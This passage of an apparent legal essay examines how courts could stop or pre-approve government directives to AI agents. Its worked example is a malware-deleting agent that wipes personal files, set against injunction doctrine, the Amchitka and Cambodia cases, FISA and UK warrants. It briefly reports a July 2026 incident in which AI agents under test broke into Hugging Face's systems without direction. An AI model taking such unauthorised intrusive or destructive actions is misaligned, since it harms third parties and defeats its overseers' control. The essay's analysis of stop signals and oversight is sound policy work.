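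Before *Winter*, a challenger with a strong legal case in the Ninth Circuit had to show only a possibility of irreparable harm. The law firm Akin Gump, in *United States Supreme Court Tightens Standard for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* (2008), concluded that the justices had rejected this "sliding scale". Lower courts have since disagreed about how much of it survives. The Ninth Circuit can still grant an injunction to a challenger who raises serious questions about legality, if the hardships fall much more heavily on her and she meets the other two requirements. An owner in California might therefore get an order even if her chance of winning is somewhat below 50%.

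The owners' second problem is showing that harm is "likely." If the agent wrongly deletes personal files on one machine in a hundred, thousands of the two million owners will almost certainly lose files, but no single owner can show that she probably will. An owner would have to argue that the intrusion itself is irreparable, or sue on behalf of everyone. People who fear a one-in-a-million failure of the power grid would not satisfy *Winter*, however bad the failure would be.

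### Counting the cost of a mistake

Judge Richard Posner had proposed a way of taking the size of the harm into account in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986). A supplier had dropped its distributor, and the distributor sued for breach of contract and won a preliminary injunction. Posner, upholding it, wrote that a judge should grant such an order if

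P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the challenger will eventually win. Hp is the irreparable harm she will suffer if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm the defendant will suffer if the judge grants it. Each side of the formula is the expected harm from one kind of mistake. Refusing the order is a mistake if the challenger deserved to win, so the expected harm is P × Hp. Granting it is a mistake if the defendant deserved to win, so the expected harm is (1 − P) × Hd.

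Suppose an owner has a one in ten chance of winning (P = 0.1). She would suffer a harm of 1,000 if the order were refused, and the agency would suffer a harm of 50 from the delay if it were granted. The expected harm is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 from refusing the order and 0.9 × 50 = 45 from granting it, so a judge using Posner's formula would grant it. A judge who requires likely success would refuse it because the owner will probably lose. With these harms, the formula favours the owner whenever her chance of winning is above about 4.8 per cent.

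Government lawyers would dispute the figure of 50. If a day's delay might let the foreign group shut down a hospital, the harm could easily exceed 111, and above that the formula favours the agency. The result then depends on a number nobody knows. Linda Mullenix, a specialist in court procedure, wanted judges to abandon the formula altogether. In *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, published in 1987, she called the attempt to reduce procedure to sums "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner had offered the formula only as an aid to analysis, and it is useful for that, because it shows that a judge who always demands likely success will sometimes allow a very large harm to avoid a small one.

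The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a further reason for caution in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Drawing on economists' work on investment, he argued that when an act is irreversible and more information is coming, it is worth giving something up to keep the choice open. As an invented example, suppose the malware operation would bring a gain of 100 if the agent can tell malware from personal files and a loss of 60 if it can't, and that both are equally likely. Running it tonight has an expected value of 20. If the agency first spent a day testing whether the agent can tell them apart, it would go ahead only if the agent could, which has an expected value of 50. The agency should therefore accept a loss of up to 30 from the delay.

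The main difficulty, which Sunstein recognised, is that precautions can be irreversible too. If the foreign group is likely to strike during the day of testing, and the expected loss from that is 40, waiting is worth only 10 and the agency should act tonight. The death of a patient because a hospital's computers failed is as permanent as the loss of a manuscript, and worse. The argument from irreversibility therefore can't justify delay in every case, but it does give a judge reason to ask what anyone would learn by waiting, which *Winter* does not require.

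### The Amchitka nuclear test

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that tested American nuclear weapons, planned to explode a five-megaton warhead deep under Amchitka, an island off Alaska. Eight environmental groups sued in July, saying the Commission's environmental impact statement had left out warnings from the government's own experts. Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) counts seven rulings by three courts in ten weeks.

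The parties spent most of that time disputing access to documents. On 30 August the trial judge ruled for the government, which also stopped the groups from gathering evidence. The D.C. Circuit reversed him on 5 October. The government then claimed that the President's privilege protected the experts' memoranda even from a judge's private inspection, but lost on 28 October. The groups received the first important documents at the start of November, just as the trial judge refused them an injunction. In one, Russell Train, chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, saw reason to fear that the blast could set off a great earthquake. The impact statement had predicted no significant effect from shaking.

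By late October the Commission had begun packing gravel into the shaft on top of the warhead, which made the device impractical to recover. The government told the judges that stopping would waste at least a year and $118 million in preparation, and might damage arms talks with the Soviet Union. In *The Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, Inc. v. Seaborg* (1971), decided three days before the test, the D.C. Circuit saw a "substantial question" about the test's legality. But it had several hundred pages of technical material and almost no time, and it refused to intervene, saying that it could not calculate the danger to the environment or to national security. Judges Bazelon and Leventhal, who later disagreed in *Ethyl* about whether judges should study technical evidence, both sat on that panel.

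The Supreme Court heard the groups at 9:30 on Saturday 6 November, the morning of the test. According to the transcript of *The Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, Inc. v. Schlesinger* (1971), Solicitor General Erwin Griswold said technicians could still stop until 12:30, Washington time. After that they would have to fire the device at five o'clock or abandon it. Griswold and one of the justices both said they had come into the case at three the previous afternoon.

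Granting or refusing a temporary order would, in effect, have settled the case. One justice observed that if the device went off that afternoon, the Court would never be able to rule. Griswold answered that the weather was worsening and the equipment was corroding, so a short stay "may well amount to a permanent injunction". The justices were apparently still debating half an hour before the deadline. They refused the order by four votes to three, without giving reasons. Justice William O. Douglas would have stopped the test so that the full Court could study the law, and Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall would have stopped it so that the Court could still decide the case. The warhead exploded on schedule without causing a disaster.

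The Commission had controlled most of the timetable. It chose the date, resisted handing over the documents and buried the device while the judges were still reading. An agency with an AI agent could put a court under the same pressure in minutes. Once the agent has cleaned the first few thousand computers, the foreign group may notice its malware disappearing and attack from the machines that remain. Government lawyers could then say, perhaps truthfully, that stopping halfway would be more dangerous than finishing.

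### The bombing of Cambodia

Two years later, in *Holtzman v. Schlesinger*, nobody disputed that the American bombing of Cambodia was causing real harm. Congress had voted to cut off funding from 15 August 1973, and the government argued that this implied permission to bomb until then. Elizabeth Holtzman, a congresswoman from New York, and several Air Force officers argued that Congress had never authorised the bombing. On 25 July Judge Orrin Judd in Brooklyn agreed and ordered it to stop, but delayed the order by two days so that the government could appeal. Steve Vladeck, a historian of the Court, calls this the first American injunction against a military operation in progress in *The Cambodia Bombing Case*, an extract published by Bunk. The appeals court in New York stayed the injunction on 27 July, so it never took effect as Judd intended.

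Justice Marshall, who handled emergency requests from New York, declined to restore the injunction on 1 August. Marshall (1973), in *Holtzman v. Schlesinger*, thought the bombing might well be unconstitutional, and noted that no responsible official had sworn that a pause would do irreparable harm. But he found balancing lives against foreign policy "virtually insurmountable", and felt that a justice acting alone should rule as he believed the whole Court would.

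Holtzman's lawyer then drove through the night to reach Douglas, who was spending the summer in Washington State. Douglas held a hearing in the Yakima courthouse on 3 August and restored Judd's order. In *Holtzman v. Schlesinger*, Douglas (1973) compared the case to one involving the death penalty. A judge who doubts whether a condemned prisoner had a fair hearing grants a stay first and rules on the law later, "because death is irrevocable". He saw no reason to weigh foreign policy against that.

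Douglas's opinion came out at 9:30 the next morning. Marshall consulted the other justices and, with seven of them agreeing, stayed Judd's order before three that afternoon (Marshall and Douglas, 1973). Douglas objected in dissent that the law required at least six justices to meet, and that telephone calls did not count. In Just Security's *No, the Defense Department Did Not “Ignore” a Judicial Order*, the lawyer who had argued for Holtzman recalls that the Pentagon had prepared instructions to suspend the bombing, but that nobody served Douglas's order on the Defense Secretary in time. On 6 August an American bomber hit the town of Neak Luong by mistake and killed more than a hundred people. The appeals court ruled against Holtzman that week, and Time's *More Revelations on Bombing* reports that Chief Justice Warren Burger refused to call a special session, which let the bombing continue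 until the deadline.

Douglas's approach is appealing for directives to autonomous weapons, where a court's mistaken refusal to stop a directive could kill people within seconds. It works less well when delay could also kill people. In an execution, the state loses little by waiting a month. In the malware case, officials would say that patients might die if the agent waited until morning, and a judge who believed them would have to weigh the risks of waiting against the risks of acting, which Douglas avoided.

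### The engineered bacteria

Challengers delayed an irreversible act when the government could not show that delay would hurt anyone. In the early 1980s Steven Lindow and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, altered a common bacterium so that it no longer helped frost form on leaves. They wanted to spray it on a row of potatoes. Living bacteria multiply and spread, so nobody could be sure of recalling them. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued because the National Institutes of Health had approved the release without preparing an environmental impact statement.

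The scientists had already postponed the potato experiment once when Rifkin threatened to go to court. They rescheduled it for around 25 May 1984, but Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued an injunction that month (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1984). The Los Angeles Times (1985) reports that he did not doubt the research or its safety and acted only because NIH might have skipped a required step. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit kept the experiment on hold but lifted Sirica's broader ban on NIH approvals of similar releases. It held that NIH had not adequately considered whether it needed an impact statement (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1985).

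The delay then grew well beyond what Sirica had ordered. Synapse's *Frosty plants* (2024) reports that county supervisors in Monterey banned a company's related test for several months, and it accepts the scientists' argument that delay might be riskier than going ahead. In August 1986 a state judge in Sacramento stopped the Berkeley test again, observing that neither the university nor the state could name any harm from waiting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Delays Test of Altered Bacteria by UC*. Another attempt to stop the first release failed the following April, when the judge found "no credible evidence" of danger, as quoted in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Testing the Future*. Stars and Stripes' *Altered bacteria released in test designed to prevent frost damage to crops* (1987) gives 24 April 1987 as the date when workers sprayed the company's bacteria on strawberry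 plants in Brentwood, California. Lindow planted his treated potatoes five days later, almost three years after the May 1984 date that Sirica had blocked.

The case gives Sunstein's argument mixed support. The postponement kept the choice open with little apparent harm and gave officials time to examine the risk properly. But any frost damage that the bacteria might have prevented also counts as harm, even if nobody could identify a particular crop ruined in 1986. Challengers to an AI directive would have their best chance in a similar situation, where a piece of analysis is missing, they have several weeks' warning and there is no emergency. An example would be an agency using an AI agent to delete old benefits records to save storage. The malware operation is less comparable because its officials can name the hospitals that a delay could harm.

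### Judges' hours and an agent's seconds

All three of those operations moved slowly enough for lawyers to get to a judge, but an ordinary request still took weeks. In a second lawsuit over Amchitka, *Aleut League v. Atomic Energy Commission*, the challengers asked for an injunction on 13 September 1971, and the judge refused it 25 days later, on 8 October (Plummer, 1971). Judges can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2025, a judge in Washington ordered a halt to deportation flights on the day he was asked, when planes were already in the air.

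The malware agent, by contrast, must clean two million computers between eleven at night and seven in the morning, which is 250,000 an hour, or about 70 a second. At the error rate in the agency's tests, about 42 owners lose personal files every minute. Suppose an owner notices the damage at midnight, her lawyer reaches the emergency duty judge at two, and the judge orders a halt at four. By then the agent has entered 1.25 million machines. The order is still worth having, because it protects the other 750,000 and saves files for about 7,500 owners. If the agency had run sixteen times as many copies, the agent would have finished at half past eleven, before the owner noticed the damage.

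Noticing the damage may take longer than holding a hearing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had directed them to do it, so the episode is not evidence of how officials behave, but it does show how long detection can take. According to OpenAI, the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, a judge's clerk would need about five working weeks to read them.

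One of the world's leading AI developers took a week to trace an attack to its own agents. Owners at home would have much less evidence. A person whose accounts vanished overnight would probably suspect a faulty disk or an ordinary criminal, and would not call a lawyer right away.

A judge's order also has to reach the agent. Douglas's order in the Cambodia case expired before anyone served it, though the Pentagon had instructions ready. Officials could make this step very quick for an AI agent by programming each copy to check for a stop signal before it enters another computer, and by naming a person on duty with authority to send the signal. The agent would then halt within seconds of a telephone call from the courthouse, though it should first finish or undo any deletion in progress, since a half-altered machine may not restart. These precautions take little work, but someone has to put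 them in place before the operation begins.

### An order for one owner or for everyone

A judge who acts in time may be able to protect only the person who sued. In January 2025 President Trump directed agencies not to recognise the citizenship of some children born in the United States, depending on their parents' immigration status. Several district judges blocked the directive nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA*, on 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that federal judges probably have no power to issue such "universal" injunctions. They may give the challengers complete relief, but other people benefit only if that relief happens to cover them.

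The effect of *CASA* depends on whether officials can carry out a directive against some people and not others. An order stopping the warhead test under Amchitka would have protected the whole region, even if only one of the eight environmental groups had won it. An AI agent can make exceptions for individuals, and the better it follows detailed instructions, the less one person's injunction protects anyone else. For example, the agency could add one owner's computer to a list of machines to skip, and the agent would leave her files alone and delete her neighbour's.

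The owners could respond by suing as a class, with a few of them representing all two million. *CASA* left that route open, and a few weeks earlier the Court had confirmed in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* that judges can temporarily protect a proposed class before formally approving it. Challengers to the citizenship directive turned to a class action, and a judge in New Hampshire blocked the directive for a nationwide class of children on 10 July, 13 days after *CASA*. A class would also help the machine owners meet *Winter*, since thousands of losses are likely among two million machines even though a loss on any one machine is unlikely. But the judge would have to find that the owners' claims are alike, and the agency would answer that some had consented, some had backups and some had no entangled files.

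The APA may also allow a court reviewing agency action to postpone the action itself, a question *CASA* did not decide. If the judge postpones the standing instruction, the agency can't use it on any machine, no matter who brought the case. The government argues that this kind of relief should also be limited to the parties. Because the APA does not cover the President, owners facing a directive he issued himself could seek only an injunction against the officials who carry it out, subject to *CASA*'s limits.

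### Making the agent wait

Judges can't work as fast as an AI agent, so Congress could require the agent to wait before carrying out a directive. Federal law already imposes automatic delays in other fields. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it, so that officials have time to go to court. When a losing bidder for a federal contract promptly protests to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, the agency must normally suspend the contract, even without a court order. A senior official can override the suspension by finding in writing that urgent circumstances require it.

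A similar law for AI might cover any directive to destroy data on more than 1,000 private computers. The agency would file the text of the directive with a court, and the agent would have to wait 72 hours before starting. The operation would not need a judge's approval and would go ahead if nobody objected. Owners now have to hurry to obtain an order before the agent finishes. The main change would be that an agency that could not wait would have to explain why in a statement signed by an official, which a judge could examine.

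The 72 hours would be useless if nobody who could sue knew they had begun. But notifying two million owners would also alert the foreign group. The court could instead give the directive's text to a security-cleared advocate who can sue on the owners' behalf. She could ask for the test results, find the ten machines in a thousand, and go to a judge with two days left. In 1971, the groups fighting the Amchitka nuclear test waited almost four months for similar documents.

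Waiting would still be dangerous in a real emergency. If the agency's analysts are right, hospitals could be under attack before the third day. An override for urgent cases deals with this, but officials who believe in an operation tend to consider it urgent, and judges have been slow to contradict them about threats. Congress could limit the override to the part of the operation that can't wait. The agent might begin that night with the computers that the foreign group could use against hospitals, and leave the rest for later.

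Sometimes the agency could get most of the benefit of a waiting period without a long delay by having the agent clean 20,000 machines and then pause for a day. At the tested error rate, about 200 owners would lose files before the pause, compared with 20,000 if the agent didn't stop, and their complaints would give the agency and any judge evidence. It would be better still for the agent to disable each infected file and keep a locked copy on the owner's computer, as antivirus programs do, so that an owner who missed her manuscript could get it back. A judge might reasonably make this a condition of letting the operation go ahead, since it would protect owners with little delay.

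Officials could get around all of these rules. A timer inside the agent gives little protection if the overseer can tell a corrigible agent to ignore it, so the supplier or the court would need to control the release. An agency could avoid a threshold of 1,000 computers by issuing about 2,000 directives for 999 machines each, which an AI agent could draft in a few minutes. To prevent this, the statute would have to treat directives with a common purpose as one.

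## Could judges approve the most dangerous directives in advance?

Under a waiting period, the agent can start when the time runs out unless somebody has persuaded a judge to stop it. Prior authorisation instead makes an act unlawful unless a judge has approved it first, so the agent has to wait for as long as the judge is undecided. With a search warrant, for example, the police apply to the judge themselves, and the householder usually learns of it when the police arrive.

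The owners in the malware example could not sue before the operation because they knew nothing about it. Under prior authorisation, nobody has to discover the directive or prove a right to sue, because the agency must justify its standing instruction to a court. The disadvantage is that the judge normally hears only from the agency.

Officials have long argued that judges do not understand security threats well enough for this work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), denying that domestic security matters are "too subtle and complex for judicial evaluation". The Nixon administration had listened without a warrant to calls involving a man accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan. The Court ruled without dissent that the government needs a judge's approval to tap telephones in domestic security cases. It did not decide whether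 the same rule applied to surveillance of foreign powers, which Congress addressed six years later.

### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a court that works almost entirely in secret. The Chief Justice selects its judges, who now number eleven, from the federal trial courts. If the FBI wants to tap a suspected spy's telephone, the government sends the court a draft application at least seven days ahead. The court may raise questions, and the government can then revise the draft, withdraw it or file a final version. To approve it, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or is about to use, that telephone. The order expires after a fixed period, and the government must apply again to continue the tap.

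Officials count the results in two ways. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and changed the proposed orders in eight. The courts' administrators count draft applications instead. Of 257 drafts for surveillance or physical searches, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely, so it changed or refused about 39 per cent.

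Section 702 of the Act, the 2008 addition at issue in *Clapper*, covers far more people. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the court to approve categories of foreign intelligence, such as terrorism. They also submit the rules analysts must follow when choosing targets, searching the collected data and handling information about Americans. A judge decides whether these rules satisfy the statute and the Constitution, taking into account how well the agencies followed the previous ones. Analysts then choose the targets themselves. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Director's office (ODNI) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, all foreigners abroad, up from 291,824 in 2024.

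The judges do sometimes refuse. In February 2025 the court rejected a new programme on drug trafficking because the rules did not say explicitly that analysts must meet a stricter test for information about Americans. The government added the wording, and the court approved the programme seven weeks later. ODNI reports that in January a judge had refused to approve a classified surveillance technique because the FBI had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to monitor.

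The March 2026 renewal was less reassuring. According to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which draws on reports in Wired and the New York Times, the court found that search filters let analysts access Americans' messages without the approvals and written justifications required by law. It ordered the government to rebuild the filters but authorised another year of collection. The government had not published the ruling by late October, six weeks after the legal deadline.

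In June, Congress let Section 702 expire, but collection continued because the court's approval lasts until March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, later testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected.

Under Section 702, judges approve a set of rules and leave hundreds of thousands of individual choices to analysts, much as a judge who approved the standing malware directive would leave the choices about two million machines to the agent. But the analysts must write down their reasons for each target, and they are collecting information, which is easier to put right than a deletion.

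### Britain's double lock

In Britain, a minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve before an intelligence agency can intercept calls or hack a computer, except in urgent cases. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the minister first decides whether the action is necessary and proportionate. The commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, then reviews that decision. Officials call this the double lock. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can ask the head commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, to reconsider.

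The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, so she asks whether the minister could lawfully and reasonably have reached that conclusion. Critics consider this weaker than a fresh decision by a judge. But the minister's signature has some value of its own. In the malware example, somebody senior would have to sign the instruction about entangled files before a judge saw it.

Commissioners have been wary of warrants that cover a whole group of people or devices. In 2019 they refused several police applications to hack groups of devices and sent others back with questions. But Leveson's office, IPCO, recorded just under 360,000 authorisations in 2023, and its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) reported that commissioners had refused few applications overall.

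Most of those authorisations concerned communications data, such as who called whom, and IPCO's staff handle these requests without a judge. The number of requests rose by 31.5 per cent between 2020 and the end of 2024, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), while the office's budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4 per cent to £15.31 million. IPCO warns that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections.

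Judges in this position depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to let Leveson see certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and Leveson did not get them until September 2024. MI5, the domestic security service, gave false evidence to both the High Court and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in cases about an informant known as Agent X. In IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (2026), Leveson published the results of an inquiry into how that happened. MI5's opponents in those cases could challenge its account, but nobody does that for a commissioner reading a warrant application.

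### Warrants to delete malware

American judges have already approved operations much like the one in the malware example. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a version of the PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The department said that hackers paid by the Chinese government had used this version to steal information, and that most owners of infected machines did not know about the infection.

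Computers infected with PlugX regularly contacted a server at a fixed internet address to fetch instructions. Sekoia, a French security company, had gained control of that address in 2023, reportedly for seven dollars. Its researchers found that the hackers had built a self-delete command into PlugX, so anyone who controlled the server could make each copy delete itself. French prosecutors organised an international clean-up, and the FBI joined it for machines in the United States.

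The FBI first tested the command to check that it removed PlugX without affecting the computer's normal functions or collecting the owner's files. In August 2024 it obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. It may have needed so many because federal search warrants normally last no more than 14 days. The last one expired on 3 January 2025. The FBI then notified owners through their internet providers.

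A 2016 change to the federal rules lets a single judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts during a hacking investigation, so one court could cover machines across the country. Senator Ron Wyden, who tried to block the change, objected that one judge could permit the government to hack thousands or even millions of devices, including those of the hackers' victims. In August 2023 the FBI used its powers on something near that scale when it removed a program called Qakbot from a network of more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States.

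These operations show that judges can approve the deletion of malware from a great many private machines in advance and without the owners' knowledge, and that officials can work under this requirement. The agency in the malware example would have trouble claiming that it had no time for a warrant when the FBI got nine for PlugX. But the FBI sent one fixed command that did the same thing on every machine, so a judge could learn nearly everything about the operation from a test on one machine. She could learn much less from testing the AI agent, because it enters through a security flaw, examines the machine and decides what to do about entangled files.

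Suppose the agency applied for a similar warrant and disclosed that its agent had wrongly deleted personal files on ten of a thousand test machines. The judge would very likely ask why the agent couldn't leave entangled files alone and report them. That question alone might save the files of about 20,000 owners. If the agency left the tests out of its application, she would probably approve the operation and might never learn about them.

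### What a low refusal rate means

Critics have called the surveillance court a rubber stamp for decades because it refuses so few applications. Its defenders answer that officials prepare applications carefully because they expect a judge to examine them. The refusal rate can't show who is right. Suppose officials have 100 plans, 30 of them unlawful. If the judge is strict, officials drop or repair 29 of the unlawful plans before filing, and she refuses the last one. If she is careless, they file all 100 as they stand, and she happens to refuse one. The refusal rate is about one per cent in both cases.

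The American count of draft applications is better evidence, because it includes changes that officials made after questions from the court. The court changed or refused 100 of 257 drafts, so it probably does not sign whatever it receives. The figures do not show how much the changes protected anyone. The U.S. Department of Justice calls the process a "robust interaction", but the department is the applicant and benefits if people believe that.

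The critics' strongest evidence is the telephone-records programme that Edward Snowden revealed. Surveillance court judges had renewed it more than thirty times since 2006, and the court did not publish a full legal justification until after the leak. An appeals court later found that Congress had never authorised the programme.

One-sided hearings also let factual mistakes through. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had granted all four. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email used in preparing one of them.

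A court can therefore improve the applications and still miss the worst problems. Judges seem fairly good at noticing gaps in an application. They do worse when nobody in court disputes the agency's facts or its reading of the law, and an AI directive would raise difficulties with both.

### The proposed drone court

All these systems approve searches or the removal of something harmful, but in February 2013 Senator Angus King suggested a court like the surveillance court to approve drone strikes on American citizens. The government had killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American preacher who had joined al-Qaeda, in Yemen in 2011 without any judge examining the evidence against him. His father had sued in 2010 to prevent it. Judge John Bates dismissed the case but found it odd that officials needed a court's approval to eavesdrop on an American abroad but not to kill him.

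Steve Vladeck told the House Judiciary Committee later that month that a drone court would probably be unconstitutional. The Constitution lets federal judges decide only "cases" and "controversies", which normally means disputes between opposing sides. Search warrant proceedings are one-sided too, but Vladeck pointed out that the person searched, unlike a person killed by a drone, may be able to challenge the warrant later, for example at a criminal trial. He preferred to let relatives sue for damages after a strike.

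Other lawyers worried about timing and about the effect on the courts. Jeh Johnson, who had recently stepped down as the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in a March 2013 speech that officials reassess a target until the last moment, considering whether he is still a threat, whether anyone could capture him, and who is nearby. A judge who approved the strike weeks earlier would not know the answers, and one who had to rule within minutes could hardly examine them. Johnson and James Robertson, a retired judge who had sat on the surveillance court, also disliked having judges issue what amounted to death warrants on secret evidence from one side. If a strike went wrong, the public might blame the courts, and judges might become less willing to question the government in later cases.

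Most of these objections have decent replies. The government had put al-Awlaki on its target list more than a year before it killed him, so a judge would have had plenty of time to consider whether he was a lawful target. A Justice Department memorandum that leaked in 2013 said that a threat could be "imminent" without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Officials who define the word so broadly can't easily argue that there is never time for a judge. A court could also appoint a lawyer to argue for the target, which would test the evidence but might not create a real dispute in the constitutional sense.

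Neal Katyal, who had represented the government in the Supreme Court, instead proposed a tribunal inside the executive branch, where national security lawyers would argue both sides before expert adjudicators. This would avoid the constitutional problem because such a tribunal would not need a constitutional "case", but the President could overrule or abolish it unless Congress protected it. President Barack Obama discussed both ideas in a speech in May 2013 without adopting either, and Congress did not create a drone court.

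The objections to a drone court are much weaker against prior approval of the malware operation. Entering a private computer is the kind of search judges have always authorised, and the owners will still be alive to sue afterwards. The objections are as strong for autonomous weapons as they were for drones in 2013, at least if a judge has to approve each strike. A standing instruction on whom a weapon may attack is a little easier to review, because officials write it beforehand and its wording does not depend on who is near the target. But an American court might still decline to rule on it because it concerns the conduct of a war.

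### Which directives would need approval?

Congress would have to define which directives need a judge's approval. A test based on a directive's effects would work better than a technical test such as the computing power used to train the model, which would cover a chatbot that answers tax questions and miss a small model that deletes files. The effects test could be a broader version of the 1,000-computer threshold for a waiting period. For example, the law might apply when a federal agency directs an AI system to destroy or disable property or data that belongs to more than 1,000 people who have not agreed and that officials could not restore within a day. A separate rule could cover directives likely to injure people, with an exception for combat.

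A threshold of this kind works poorly for small chances of enormous harm. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of cutting off electricity for all 340 million people in the United States, the expected number of people affected is 340, which is under 1,000. Congress could require approval for any directive that officials or the supplier believed might shut down a national system, whatever the odds. Agencies would then have a reason not to ask their engineers about the odds, so the law would also have to require them to ask.

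The standing instruction is the best thing for a judge to approve. She would learn too little from a general policy about what will happen, and she could never keep up with individual commands. The Constitution already requires warrants to describe "particularly" what officials may search and seize. An instruction to "remove the malware and avoid unnecessary damage" leaves nearly everything to the agent. A judge could insist on one that names the family of malware, requires the agent to leave entangled files in place and includes an expiration date.

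The judge would also need to know which model would follow the instruction, because two models can interpret the same sentence differently. If the agency replaced the model or gave it new tools, it would have to repeat its tests and return to court. Engineers could still narrow the instruction without the judge's approval, since they often need to fix things quickly and a narrower instruction does less damage.

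### Too many directives

The surveillance court received about five draft applications a week in 2025. Suppose government AI systems eventually generate 1,000 directives a day that meet the threshold. If each took a judge two hours, the court would need 250 judges working eight-hour days. IPCO handles far more requests than the surveillance court only because staff decide most of them. AI agents would make the problem worse, because they can draft applications as quickly as directives, and better drafting doesn't make an application quicker to check.

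Yearly approval of whole programmes would reduce the work, as it does under Section 702, but the judge would no longer see what happened to individual people. She could learn some of this by checking a random sample. If an agent wrongly deletes files on one machine in a hundred, a sample of 300 machines has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. The same sample would almost certainly miss a mistake that affected one machine in 100,000, yet in an operation on two million computers about 20 owners would lose their files.

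Approval in stages would help with some of these rarer mistakes. The agent would pause after its first 20,000 machines and continue only after the judge had read the results and agreed. The PlugX warrants gave a court a chance to do something similar, since the FBI had to keep returning for new ones.

### Emergencies

Both the American and British systems let officials act before a judge approves when there is no time to ask. In the United States, the Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance but must apply to the court within seven days. In Britain, a judicial commissioner must decide whether to approve an urgent warrant by the end of the third working day after the minister issues it. If the commissioner refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected.

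These deadlines suit surveillance, which usually lasts for weeks and produces results that can be deleted later. The malware agent finishes in eight hours, so a judge ruling on the third working day could find that the agency had acted unlawfully but would be too late to stop the agent. An emergency rule for AI should therefore limit how much the agent may do before a judge rules, as well as how long officials may wait. At 70 machines a second, the agent would reach a limit of 20,000 in less than five minutes. It would then have to pause until the duty judge ruled by telephone, as federal judges already do for urgent warrants.

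Officials would also be tempted to call every directive urgent. In Britain, police and other authorities began marking more of their requests for communications data as "Priority 2", a category meant only for urgent operational needs, and IPCO had to work with them to reverse the trend. Congress could discourage this by requiring the head of the agency to sign each emergency directive personally, and by publishing the number that judges later refused to confirm.

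Many emergencies are predictable enough for a judge to consider in advance. In *United States v. Grubbs* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a warrant that took effect only after a suspect received a particular parcel. Similarly, the computer-security agency could ask a judge in March to approve an operation that would begin only if the malware started to activate. The judge would have weeks to study the tests, and the agent could still start within seconds of the trigger. The judge would need to define the trigger precisely, because a trigger such as "when the analysts believe an attack is likely" would let the agency begin whenever it wanted. The approval should also expire after a few months, since both the malware and the model may have changed by then.

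### Who would argue for the owners?

Since 2015 the surveillance court has been able to call on outside experts, or *amici curiae* (friends of the court), when an application raises a new or important legal question. They can argue for privacy or explain a technology. The judge can decide that an expert isn't needed. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* lists how often judges declined to appoint one each year and whom they did appoint.

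A court for AI directives would need something stronger, because almost every application would raise new questions about how a model behaves. Congress could create a permanent office of security-cleared lawyers and engineers with the right to oppose any application and appeal. In the malware case, its lawyers would argue that "mitigate threats" does not authorise anyone to enter private computers. Its engineers would ask for a copy of the agent and run it on a thousand machines of their own. If the agency had left the ten wrong deletions out of its application, the engineers would have a good chance of finding similar errors within hours.

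A special advocate in a surveillance case can't check the government's account in this way, because she can read the FBI's description of an informant but can't rerun the conversation. The test depends on the agency handing over the same model, instruction and tools that it plans to use. The court could record a fingerprint of the approved files and have the supplier confirm that the version in use still matched it. After a few hundred cases, the opposing office would also become familiar with the agency's officials, and it might stop raising objections that had failed before. Appointing some of its lawyers from private practice for short terms would help a little, if enough of them could get security clearance.

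## What is review worth after an irreversible act?

If no judge stopped the malware agent or had to approve it, the owners of the files will sue after the files are gone. The help a court can still give them depends on what the agent did, because acts can be irreversible in different ways.

The most familiar irreversible losses are physical. A court cannot restore a manuscript after an AI agent has erased the only copy, or revive a patient who died because a hospital's computers failed. Courts award money instead, which works well for a wrecked computer, less well for a manuscript, and hardly at all for a death.

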